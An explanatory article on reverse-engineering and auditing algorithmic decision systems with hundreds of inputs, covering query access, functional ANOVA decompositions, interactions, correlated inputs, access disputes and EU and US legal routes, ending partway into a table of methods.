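# Reverse-engineering decision systems with hundreds of inputs so that auditors can understand them

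## From one input to hundreds: what an auditor asks and why it becomes hard

A decision system is a model together with the rules and thresholds that turn its outputs into decisions about people or content. Lenders use such systems to score loan applicants, hospitals to estimate a patient's risk, welfare offices to pick files for fraud investigation, and online platforms to order what their users see. The model takes in recorded quantities, such as age or days at an address, called inputs (engineers and statisticians also say "features" or "variables"), and returns one or more numbers, called outputs. The number of inputs varies widely. Credit scores often use a few dozen, according to Gilson (2022), in *Trust but Verify*, while a machine-learning model for the same job might use more than 600. Rotterdam's welfare-fraud score had 315.

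An auditor is someone who judges what a system does without having built it, such as a regulator, researcher, journalist or hired examiner. Auditors who cannot rely on the owner's documents have to work backwards from the system's behavior, which is usually called reverse engineering. The basic step is a query, which means submitting one set of input values and recording the output. An auditor who can only submit queries has black-box access, while one with white-box access can also see the model's code or its parameters, the numbers set during training.

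In the 1970s and 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a computer program that lowered the chances of women and of ethnic minorities, whose origin it inferred from surnames and places of birth. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues, 2018) cites the case as evidence that automated discrimination does not need machine learning. By the early 2010s, journalists were probing such programs from outside. *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting* (Diakopoulos, 2013) collects five of their investigations and describes the method behind them. A black box "actually has two little openings", one for inputs and one for outputs, and a person who varies the inputs and watches the outputs can form a theory of what happens in between. Diakopoulos tested the autocomplete functions of Google and Bing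 this way, entering 110 sex-related words to see which returned no suggestions, then entering them again with "child" in front. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* had to simulate shoppers with different locations and browsing histories to work out how online stores set their prices. ProPublica could not set any inputs when it studied the targeted emails of the 2012 Obama campaign, so it gathered thousands of messages from recipients, surveyed the recipients about themselves, and looked for patterns.

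ProPublica's position is common. An auditor may have only a fixed sample of past decisions, or may not know the full list of inputs, and Pedreschi and colleagues treat both as harder variants of the same problem. Having many inputs is a separate obstacle, which remains even when an auditor can query the system at will and can name every input.

### A model with one input

Suppose a model uses a single input, age, to predict the probability that a stroke patient will die within six months. An auditor queries it at ages 20, 23, 26 and so on up to 98, which takes 27 queries, and plots the outputs. For practical purposes, that curve fully describes the model. If the hospital records age in whole years, 82 queries cover every value from 18 to 99 and leave nothing to discover about the model's behavior.

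Many risk models add up effects on the log-odds scale, and audits often use the same scale. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). They equal 0 at a probability of 50% and about −1.4 at 20%, and they rise without limit as p approaches 100%. The scale is convenient because adding effects on it never pushes a probability below 0 or above 100%. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a patient's risk from 20% to about 40%. A threshold then turns the predicted risk into a decision. If the hospital flags everyone whose predicted risk exceeds 30%, the threshold is a horizontal line across the plot at −0.85, and the auditor reads off the ages at which the curve crosses it.

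The curve's shape depends on the kind of model. A plain logistic regression gives a straight line in log-odds. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of small units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and applies a fixed curve to it. With one input, the result is usually a smooth line. Gradient-boosted trees add up hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Each tree sorts patients by yes/no conditions, such as whether age exceeds 71, and adds a fixed amount for each group, so the resulting curve is a staircase. An additive model is a sum of separate curves, one per input, sometimes with a few terms for pairs of inputs.

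These problems are fairly easy to manage when there is only one input. If a staircase's outputs at ages 65 and 68 are far apart, two more queries locate the step between them. For a finely measured input such as income, halving the interval ten times narrows the location about a thousandfold. The auditor would miss only a spike that begins and ends between neighboring query points. A denser grid makes that less likely and takes few extra queries.

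With more inputs, the kind of model matters a good deal, and a model's accuracy doesn't show how it makes its predictions. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, used records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients, to train four kinds of model on 25 inputs: a logistic regression, an additive model with up to ten pair terms, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network. The four models are very different functions, but their C statistics on later patients all fell between 0.789 and 0.794. The C statistic is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not.

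### Three questions

Liu and Yang start from what a clinician or regulator wants to know about a model: what it computes, where it is wrong, and whether the unexpected patterns in it are real. These questions need different evidence, which is easy to see when the model has only one input.

An auditor can determine what the model computes from queries alone, but finding out where it is wrong requires an outside standard, such as medical knowledge, the law, or the operator's own description of the system. For example, an auditor might find that predicted risk jumps by a full unit of log-odds on a patient's 71st birthday. The auditor can identify this as an error once a doctor points out that nothing happens to patients on that birthday. To test whether an auditor would find faults in their models, Liu and Yang planted some, including an abrupt step of this size.

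The last question is whether a pattern in the model also holds in the world. If the curve dips between ages 50 and 60, patients in their fifties may really do better, or the training data may happen to include some who did unusually well. More queries cannot settle this, because the model returns the same dip every time. The auditor needs outcomes from patients who were not in the training data. A language model working as auditor examined eight stroke models without planted faults and drew from them 601 relationships that were not established medical knowledge. In patients who joined the trial later, 11% of these relationships held, compared with 6% for random pairs of inputs with randomly chosen directions.

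### Why a grid of queries fails

An auditor can't extend the one-input plot to hundreds of inputs by querying every combination of values. With ten values per input, one input needs 10 queries, two need 100, and 25 need 10²⁵, which would take around 300 billion years at a million queries per second.

This overstates the difficulty for many real systems, because most of their inputs have fewer than ten values. In the stroke models, 21 of the 25 inputs are yes/no, one counts from 0 to 8, and only age, blood pressure and hours since onset take many values. Ten values for each of those three gives about 19 billion combinations, which a fast computer with unrestricted access could try in an afternoon. But nobody can read a table of 19 billion rows, and having it would not help answer the questions about errors and about the world. So an auditor needs a short description at least as much as a large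 supply of queries. With 315 inputs, even building the table is impossible, since if every input were yes/no there would be 2³¹⁵ combinations, a number with 95 digits.

### Breaking the function into pieces

Mathematicians have a standard way of describing such a function piece by piece. For three inputs it reads:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + f₁₃(x₁, x₃) + f₂₃(x₂, x₃) + f₁₂₃(x₁, x₂, x₃)

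The constant f₀ is the average output. Terms with one input are main effects, each a curve like the age plot. Terms with two or more inputs are interactions, the part of the output that depends on several inputs together and is not the sum of their separate effects. A term's order is the number of inputs it has. Statisticians call the full sum the functional ANOVA decomposition, after the analysis of variance. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) trace it from Wassily Hoeffding's 1948 work on independent inputs, through Charles Stone's 1994 work, to Giles Hooker's 2007 extension to dependent inputs.

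When the inputs are independent, an auditor can compute every piece from averages. The main effect of age at 80 is the average output over all patients aged 80, minus the overall average. The pair term for age 80 and a blood pressure of 180 is the average output over patients with both, minus the two main effects and the overall average. A triple term is the average output over patients with all three values, minus the three pair terms, the three main effects and the overall average.

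This method fails when inputs are dependent, because patients aged 80 also differ from the rest in many other respects, and the average for age 80 includes the effects of those differences. Hooker's version determines all the pieces jointly and requires each piece to be uncorrelated with any function of a smaller subset of its own inputs. A pair term therefore contains only what a sum of two single-input curves could not represent. Under fairly mild conditions on the data, exactly one set of pieces meets this requirement.

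The number of terms of order k, for d inputs, is the number of ways to choose k things from d:

| Inputs | Main effects | Pairs | Triples | All terms, with the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,024 |
| 25 | 25 | 300 | 2,300 | 33,554,432 |
| 315 | 315 | 49,455 | 5,159,805 | 2³¹⁵ ≈ 6.7 × 10⁹⁴ |

For yes/no inputs, the last column equals the number of input combinations, so the complete decomposition is as large as a table listing the output for every combination. Dropping the higher-order terms makes it shorter, but this is safe only to the extent that those terms are small.

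A decomposition that stops at pairs of inputs still leaves many coefficients to estimate, because a curve over one input takes several and a surface over two takes more. Ferrere and colleagues count 1 + dM + ½d(d−1)M² coefficients for d inputs, if each curve takes M and each surface M². With M = 5, that makes 7,626 for 25 inputs and 1,237,951 for 315. An ordinary least-squares fit needs at least as many queries as coefficients to have a unique solution, so a decomposition up to pairs of a 315-input system takes more than a million queries unless the auditor can rule out most of the pairs. White-box access does not reduce the number of coefficients, because the terms belong to the function itself.

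### A case small enough to do by hand

Suppose a model has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and computes f = x₁ + x₂ + 2·x₁·x₂. An auditor who starts at (0, 0) and changes either input alone sees the output rise from 0 to 1. At (1, 1) the model returns 4, not the 2 that the auditor would expect from adding the two increases.

Starting from (1, 1) also gives a wrong prediction. Switching off either input there lowers the output by 3, so adding the two effects predicts an output of −2 at (0, 0), but the actual output is 0. Each measurement of an input's effect was correct, but only for one value of the other input.

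Averaging is the usual remedy. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, describe the most common form, the partial dependence plot. To make one, an auditor sets one input to a chosen value for everybody in the data, averages the predictions, and repeats this for the next value. If the four combinations of x₁ and x₂ are equally common, the average output is 0.5 when x₁ = 0 and 2.5 when x₁ = 1, so the plot gives x₁ an effect of 2. But the effect is 1 in every case where x₂ = 0 and 3 in every case where x₂ = 1, so the plot is wrong for each individual case. Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026), in *SAILS*, build a more concrete example, a model of electricity demand in which the hour of day has a different effect on weekdays than at weekends. The single averaged curve for the hour matches neither.

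The best purely additive copy of the toy function has these outputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | Model | Best additive copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3.5 |

The copy does well on the usual measure, R², reproducing 89% of the variation in the model's outputs (R² = 0.89). But with a threshold of 3.75, the model flags the case (1, 1) and the copy flags no cases.

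The size of the interaction also depends partly on how effects are divided between terms. In the formula as written, the interaction's coefficient is 2. In the averaged decomposition, the pair term is only ±0.5, because the main effects have absorbed the rest. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues call this an identifiability problem in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*. Effects can be moved freely between main effects and interactions without changing any predictions, so two descriptions that seem to contradict each other may describe the same function. They resolve this with the convention that an interaction keeps only what the lower-order terms cannot represent. An auditor who reports that "x₁ and x₂ interact with strength 2" has to say which convention was used.

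Whether two inputs interact also depends on the scale of the output. Suppose a patient has a 10% risk and two factors each add 1 to the log-odds, with no interaction. Either factor alone raises the risk to 23%, and both together raise it to 45%. On the probability scale, the pair adds 35 percentage points, more than the 26 from summing their separate effects, so the factors interact on that scale even though they don't in log-odds.

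Interactions can be much harder to detect than the one in the toy example. In an earlier study, *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained neural networks on simulated patients with brain hemorrhage. They planted a relationship between two laboratory values, each ranging from 0 to 10, so that risk rose only when both were high. In the formula that generated the patients, raising either value from 2 to 8 while the other stays at 2 changes the log-odds by about 0.004, whereas raising both changes them by 1.6. An auditor who started with both values low and varied one input at a time would have ruled out both.

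### Correlated inputs, people who do not exist, and more than one output

In real data, inputs are correlated. Older applicants have longer credit histories, and patients with severe strokes have several deficits at once. This correlation causes two problems, and fixing one can make the other worse.

An auditor who can only read a system's records, not query it, cannot always tell which input it uses. ProPublica reported that the Obama campaign was targeting one email message by age, but learned after the election that the campaign had used donation history, which was correlated with age. In the toy case, suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the records. The only recorded outputs are then 0 and 4, and 4x₁, 4x₂, 2x₁ + 2x₂ and 4·x₁·x₂ all fit them perfectly. No statistical method can choose among these formulas, because the records contain no case in which their outputs differ.

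An auditor can break the tie by querying the model with (1, 0), whether or not such a person exists, but it is hard to know how far to trust the answer. Hooker and Mentch point out that a procedure that varies pregnancy status independently of sex will evaluate pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give a similar warning about retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. The model returns a number for each of these cases, but training never constrained that number, so it reflects how that kind of model happens to behave far from its data.

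Hooker and Mentch measured how much this can distort an audit. They simulated data with ten inputs whose true weights they knew, and fitted linear models, neural networks and random forests (averages of many decision trees). They then ranked the inputs by shuffling each one's values among the cases and measuring how much worse the predictions became. When the inputs were independent, the ranking was correct for every type of model. When the first two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, the rankings from the forests and neural networks put them above three others with exactly the same weight, and often above one whose weight was 20% larger. The ranking from the linear models was still correct, because a straight line continues in the same way where there are no data.

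This result is more awkward for an auditor than for a data scientist who wants to learn about the world. A model's output for a pregnant man is part of what the model computes, so a query that returns it is valid. But no decision about anyone will ever depend on that output, and an importance score that averages over thousands of such cases mostly describes how the model treats people who do not exist. Restricting queries to plausible people avoids this problem but brings back the ambiguity that ProPublica encountered. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026), which comes from largely the same group as the generalized version, treats that ambiguity as a property of the data that no method can remove. When many combinations of categories never occur, the decomposition is no longer unique.

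Each additional output adds work for the auditor. A system that returns 20 scores has 20 decompositions, and an input that is negligible in one may dominate another. The rules that turn scores into decisions also add dependencies that the scores don't have. Suppose the score is x₁ + x₂, with no interaction, and the system flags a case when the score reaches 2. Starting from (0, 0), raising either input to 1 leaves the decision unchanged, but raising both to 1 flags the case. The threshold creates an interaction between the inputs, which is a good reason to ask for scores as well as decisions. If the system ranks posts in a feed, each post's place also depends on the scores of all the others.

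The output an auditor can reach also sometimes differs from the one users get. Diakopoulos recounts how the journalist Michael Keller used an iPhone programming interface to find words that the phone's spelling correction would not correct, then noticed that the phone did correct some of them when a person typed them. Some later stage was changing the result, so Keller ended up scripting simulated phones to type the words.

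### What makes the task feasible

Audits can succeed because the functions that people build and train are usually far from the worst case. If the worst-case counts applied, an audit of a 315-input system would be hopeless.

Often only a few inputs matter. If 10 of 315 do, an auditor who has identified them has 45 pairs and 120 triples to consider, as in the third row of the table above. The *Wall Street Journal* found this kind of pattern at Staples. The store could in principle have used anything in a shopper's browser, but the distance to a rival's shop accounted for about 90% of the pattern in its prices.

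There may also be few interactions, even when many inputs matter. The stroke models have 25 inputs, which form 300 possible pairs. The language model that audited them wrote simpler copies of each. These copies had a median of 128 terms, about 25 of which were products of two inputs, and they reproduced the log-odds with an average R² of 0.976. When few pairs interact, special methods can find them without testing every pair.

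Interactions also tend to be of low order, meaning that each involves few inputs. Experimenters have long used a rule of thumb, the sparsity-of-effects principle, that main effects and low-order interactions drive most responses. *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (2025) describes the common practice of keeping only orders one and two for ease of interpretation. Order one alone gives the classic additive model, and including pairs gives the extended additive model. For at least some systems, such as some gradient-boosted trees, low orders are reasonable to assume because of how the model is built. If each tree splits on at most two inputs along any path, the sum of even a thousand trees cannot contain an interaction among three inputs.

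The best direct evidence comes from Ferrere and colleagues, who rebuilt trained models from main effects and, at most, pairwise interactions on six public datasets with between 8 and 81 inputs. R² ranged from 0.85 to 0.99 for gradient-boosted trees and ordinary neural networks. These are a fairer test than the models that reached 1.00, which were additive by design. On the superconductor dataset, which has 81 inputs, main effects alone reached 0.86 for the trees and 0.89 for the network. Heiß and colleagues also consider main effects and pairs adequate in many cases, though their own method for analyzing pairs works poorly under strong correlation or when higher-order interactions are present.

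Auditors still need to check case by case whether a system is low order. In one experiment in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, main effects alone reached an R² of only 0.54, and a larger fit reached 0.77. Six datasets is also a small sample, and none has close to 315 inputs.

A copy of a model can also have a high R² and still miss the kind of fault an auditor is looking for. Liu and Yang trained one network on simulated records in which the deaths of women farmers over 65 were under-reported, to mimic families taking patients home to die. The network's log-odds for that group were 1.6 too low. The group makes up about 4% of patients, and because sex, occupation and age together define it, the error is partly an interaction of order three. Suppose the log-odds in such a model have a variance of 2 across all patients. A copy that missed this error completely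 but was perfect everywhere else would still have an R² of about 0.95.

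## Settling the question and getting access

Liu and Yang could say that the log-odds for older women farmers were 1.6 too low because they had simulated the patients and knew the true risk. An auditor of a real system doesn't know the true risk. The claim that a group's scores are "too low" is meaningless until the auditor specifies what they are being compared with, and the choice of comparison can reverse the finding.

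The same model's risk predictions for a group can be high, low or neither, depending on what the auditor compares them with. Suppose a lender's model predicts an average default risk of 10% for group A and 16% for group B. Group B's predicted risk is high compared with group A's. But if 10% of group A and 20% of group B went on to default, the prediction for group B was 4 percentage points too low. The auditor might also resubmit every application with only the group changed and find that no prediction changes, so group B's predicted risk is neither high nor low compared with that of otherwise identical applicants.

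The population needs to be defined just as carefully. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since 2023, lets employers use automated hiring tools only if the tools have had an independent bias audit within the past year. The audit must report how often the tool selects people of each sex and each race or ethnicity. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, show that the law leaves open much of who gets counted. Employers may leave out some periods of past data if they disclose the omission. Candidates who did not report their race are left out of the racial comparison, because the rules forbid auditors to infer it. The rules also do not settle whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process. Each choice changes who is in the comparison and may change the result.

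Cen and Alur suggest writing the question as a formula g, so that the system f complies if g(f) ≤ 0. For equal selection rates, the formula is:

g(f) = |selection rate in group 1 − selection rate in group 2| − η

Here η is the largest gap allowed, and both rates are averages over a stated population. If the rule is instead that similar people should get similar scores, g compares the difference between two people's scores with the difference between the people, and its value is the result for the worst pair.

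An auditor also has to decide which side must prove its case. Suppose η is 5 percentage points, and a tool selects 50% of one group and 35% of the other. An auditor who presumes compliance must show that the gap exceeds 5 points by more than chance would explain. With 50 records per group, the excess of 10 points is about one standard error, so the tool passes. With 500 per group, it is more than three standard errors, so the tool fails. The employer therefore gains by handing over fewer records, and Cen and Alur see this incentive in the New York law. Presuming non-compliance reverses the incentive. An employer whose tool selected exactly half of each group could not show with 50 records per group that the gap was under 5 points, but could with 1,000. The city's rules call for enough data to be "statistically significant" but don't specify which presumption applies. If compliance is presumed,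 no amount of data can confirm with statistical significance that a tool complies.

Settling the question early also helps an auditor avoid being misled by false alarms, which can be numerous when a system has hundreds of inputs. An auditor who tests each of 315 inputs for a difference between groups, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, should expect about 16 false alarms even if nothing is wrong with the system. The auditor can reduce this risk by writing down the main question beforehand and setting aside some records to recheck any other findings. An economic argument also supports aiming an audit at one specified harm.

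### What each level of access makes answerable

Published documents can show what a system is for, which inputs it takes and which stages an application passes through. Cen and Alur use the word "skeleton" for a description of the parts and their connections without the trained parameters. When X, formerly Twitter, released the skeleton of its recommendation system, readers learned that half of a user's feed came from accounts the user followed. Details of the training procedure can expose a questionable design choice. Around 2017, a formula behind Facebook's news feed gave reactions such as the angry emoji five times the weight of a "like", which amplified emotional content. The company noticed the problem in 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021.

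A document only describes a design, though, and two models with the same design and training data can behave differently. Auditors often lack even the documents. In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, Feathers describes how the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit, requested information about a benefits-fraud system called Fraudcaster. Some agencies released contracts that listed validation tests but refused to release the results. The center never obtained a full list of the system's inputs.

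An auditor can query the finished model to learn whether changing an applicant's address changes the score, by how much, and whether the effect depends on the other inputs. Social scientists had long used the same design to study human decision-makers. Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, cite a 2004 experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious resumes. Resumes with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with African-American-sounding names.

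An auditor who invents the cases can't tell how many real people resemble them. Queries might reveal a heavy penalty for applicants under 25 in shared housing, but only real applications show whether one applicant in ten or one in ten thousand fits that description. With real input data the auditor can measure average scores and selection rates by group, if the data record the group. Using real data also avoids testing combinations that never occur, such as the pregnant men in Hooker and Mentch's example.

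The model file contains the trained parameters. An auditor who has it can run any number of queries without the operator watching, and can answer some questions that querying alone cannot settle. For example, if no tree in a gradient-boosted model splits on nationality, then nationality cannot directly affect the score. With queries alone, even a large number of them, the auditor could conclude only that this is likely. Experiments are needed to determine how much more auditors can learn from the parameters.

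Source code shows what happens before and after the model runs, such as how the operator turns raw records into inputs, what value replaces a blank field, and which rules override the score. A model file might contain a sensible curve for income while the code enters a zero for everyone who left the income box empty.

An auditor cannot tell from any of this how often the system is wrong, because measuring errors requires recorded outcomes, which the model does not contain. Without them, an auditor can compare groups' scores but not their error rates. Suppose a fraud score flags 200 of 1,000 people in each of two groups, so the flag rates are equal. Investigations then find that 200 people in group A committed fraud, of whom the system had flagged 150, and that 100 in group B did, of whom it had flagged 50. The system therefore wrongly flagged 50 of the 800 honest people in group A, or about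 6%, and 150 of the 900 in group B, or about 17%.

Training data with outcomes make such a calculation possible and show whether a strange pattern comes from only a few cases. But error rates are usually lower on the training records than on new cases, so the auditor should also ask for later outcomes. The records may also have systematic gaps. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and a welfare office finds fraud only in the cases it investigates.

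Interviews with staff can establish why the developers chose an input, which warnings they received, and whether caseworkers follow the score or ignore it. The developers' reasons can matter legally because intent is relevant in much of US law. Cen and Alur point out that an auditor cannot infer intent from a trained model. Feathers quotes journalists at Lighthouse Reports who call the training data, model file and code the "holy trinity of algorithmic accountability". The journalists requested such material from European governments, but only Rotterdam provided the model file.

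### The dispute over black-box access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need white-box access and also "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation, data and the results of internal tests. Cen and Alur agree that broader access can help, but treat queries as the minimum for any audit and as sufficient for some. In the blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), mathbabe, a working auditor of algorithms, rejects all five of Casper and colleagues' objections to query-only audits. Much of the evidence for those objections comes from language models and image classifiers, so not all of it applies to credit or welfare scores.

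One objection is that a system has too many possible inputs for queries to give a general understanding. Auditors fall back on rules of thumb about what to try, and miss failures that ordinary test cases do not trigger. mathbabe replies that auditors can use all the historical data they can get to see how the system treated actual people. That is a good answer for common harms but a weak one for rare harms. If 1,000 randomly chosen cases turn up no failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, but a fault affecting one applicant in 100,000 would almost certainly go undetected. Casper and colleagues say that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything without further assumptions. Cen and Alur in effect accept this, since their method requires the auditor to state assumptions about the population and the kind of model.

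Casper and colleagues also object that queries do not let auditors study a system's components separately, such as a filter that screens the inputs. This is not a flaw according to mathbabe, because an auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong, and finding out where is the job of whoever fixes it. Cen and Alur even see an advantage in black-box tests, because they cover the system from end to end and still work after the developer replaces a part. However, decisions alone may not be enough if a regulator wants to know whether a disparity comes from the model or from the threshold.

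The most serious objection is that black-box results can mislead. They depend on which queries the auditor chose, and a system may pass simple tests for discrimination while its internal reasoning remains biased. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the flaw. mathbabe does not mind what the reasoning looks like as long as the system consistently passes a battery of tests. This is reasonable when the developer cannot tell a test from a real case, but otherwise passing the tests is weak evidence of how the system handles other cases.

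The two sides disagree less about how reliable explanations are than about what auditors should do about it. Casper and colleagues note that black-box methods often misidentify what caused a decision. mathbabe agrees, calls explanations of algorithms "almost always nonsense", and would rather test for harm. Explanations supplied by the audited party may also mislead. But auditors cannot always avoid explanations, because the law sometimes entitles people to one.

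The remaining objection is that queries do little to help anyone fix a system. mathbabe answers that an auditor who also sold repairs would have a conflict of interest. Cen and Alur concede the objection and add that a test of average behavior does not show whether the system made a mistake about a particular person.

Cen and Alur argue that queries provide evidence about the specific model under audit, which training data and design documents cannot. Queries also expose fewer trade secrets, allow tests before release, and let auditors use one procedure on many systems. How much access an auditor needs beyond queries depends on the question. New York's law concerns selection rates, so Cen and Alur see no clear need for anything more than queries and a suitable population of applicants. An audit of the developers' intentions or practices would need far more.

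Operators often refuse deeper access because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce that risk. An operator can let auditors run white-box tools remotely without letting them copy the parameters. It can also give auditors a mock model and mock data for developing tests, then run those tests on the real model and data. Auditors can also work on the operator's premises, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites. Financial auditors already work under confidentiality clauses and rules on conflicts of interest.

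### Checking that the audited model is the one in use

Cen and Alur argue that a company's recruiters can behave differently when they know of an audit, whereas an AI system will give an auditor the same outputs it would give anyone. This holds only if the auditor is given the same model that scores the public, and they list this among the problems still to solve. The operator might substitute a model with fewer problems or send last year's file by mistake.

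To check directly that the examined model is the one in use, the auditor can pick past decisions at random, run the recorded inputs through it, and compare the results with the scores people received. If the two models differ in 1% of cases, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one mismatch. If they differ in 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 for the same chance. The operator should not choose the sample, and some of the records should come from other sources, such as letters that applicants kept. An auditor concerned about a particular group should sample within it, because a substitute model might differ from the live one only for that group.

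A cryptographic commitment fixes the model file in advance. On the day of deployment, the operator runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint or deposits it with a regulator. Later, the auditor computes the fingerprint of the file they receive and compares it with the original. Changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct a different file that matches. Publishing the fingerprint doesn't give away the model, because it reveals nothing useful about the parameters.

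A match proves that the auditor has the file the operator committed to, but not that the operator's servers run that file, so the auditor still needs the sampled decisions. The commitment should also cover the input-preparation code and the thresholds applied to the model's output, because changing either can alter decisions without changing the model file.

Findings about a model may no longer hold after it is retrained, so the operator should make a new commitment and the auditor should repeat the tests. Rerunning the old queries shows what has changed, but a developer who has seen them could tune the new model to pass, so each round also needs queries the developer has not seen. Under New York's annual audit, a retrained hiring tool can be in use for months before it is examined again. It is better to repeat the audit when the model changes. The EU AI Act takes this approach by requiring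 a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified.

### Legal routes in late 2026

In the European Union, a person subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" under the General Data Protection Regulation. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on February 27, 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22). An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

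The company cannot simply invoke trade secrets either. It must give the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer sees. An earlier ruling, SCHUFA, extended the rules to companies that only supply scores. Mondaq's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* explains that a score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract.

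This right belongs to the individual and covers one decision, so it does not give an auditor access to the system. An explanation based on changing one input at a time can also be true but incomplete if reversing the decision would have required changing two inputs together.

The Digital Services Act goes further, but it covers online services and doesn't help an auditor of a bank or a welfare office. It requires annual independent audits of very large platforms and search engines (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). Under Article 40, regulators can demand explanations of how a recommendation system works, and researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks. A delegated act with the detailed procedure has been in force since October 29, 2025. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets.

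The EU AI Act classifies credit scoring of individuals and decisions on eligibility for public benefits as high-risk uses, and requires a conformity assessment before a system for these uses goes on the market. Depending on the system, the provider or an approved outside body carries out the assessment. Regulators can obtain documentation and training data, as well as source code when other tests prove insufficient. People affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask what role the system played. The Act gives journalists and independent researchers no comparable right to inspect a model. Its duties start on different dates, so an auditor has to check which ones already apply to a given system.

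US lenders have long had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender must disclose the principal reasons, and these must be factors the system scored, even if their connection to creditworthiness is unclear. More than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so it can give "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

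The CFPB accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who barely passed, or below the average for all applicants. These two methods can give different answers. Suppose an applicant scores 10 points for length of residence and 40 for payment history. If people who barely passed average 30 and 45, the main reason is length of residence, where the shortfall is 20 points rather than 5. If all applicants average 28 and 65, the main reason is payment history, where the shortfall is 25 points rather than 18. Both methods also require a separate score for each factor, which a model with strong interactions doesn't provide unless the lender first adopts a convention for dividing up the effects.

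In 2022 the bureau issued a circular on credit denials by complex algorithms. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the circular said that a lender cannot excuse non-compliance by claiming its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. The bureau withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), along with a 2023 circular on the notices sent to applicants (Forvis Mazars, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements*, 2025). Lenders are still legally required to give the actual reasons for a denial.

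The legal meaning of a group difference has changed more. Under a rule in effect since July 21, 2026, the CFPB no longer accepts that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact, meaning practices that are neutral on their face but harm one group more (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026). On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the change, according to a press release from an organization that represents them (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). It was the second such suit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). An auditor who finds a gap between groups in a US credit model can still report it, but must say which legal standard, if any, it breaches.

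Banks also examine their own models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other regulators on April 17, replaced guidance from 2011. It describes "effective challenge", which is criticism of a model by independent experts with enough standing to force changes, and "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's outputs with what happened. It treats understanding and monitoring a purchased model as sound practice, even though the vendor may withhold code, data or methods. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI. It is not binding, and examiners will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the other two regulators, also rescinded that agency's 1997 guidance on examining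 credit-scoring models. None of these documents gives outsiders access to banks' models.

Outsiders can file public-records requests about government systems, but Feathers reports that US agencies regularly refuse them on trade-secret grounds when a private company built the system. Michigan's unemployment-fraud system, MiDAS, automatically denied benefits to tens of thousands of qualified applicants, with an error rate of 93%. The applicants' lawyers learned most of what they know about its design through lawsuits. In 2021 more than 30 state legislators sponsored a bill to have an independent expert audit the system's source code and algorithms, but it never got out of committee.

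## Finding which inputs matter, directly and through proxies

An auditor who can query a system with hundreds of inputs first has to find out which of them affect the output. It makes sense to start with a method that rules out most inputs using few queries, then use more queries on the rest. In this table, n is the number of inputs.

| Method | What it measures | Queries | For 315 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
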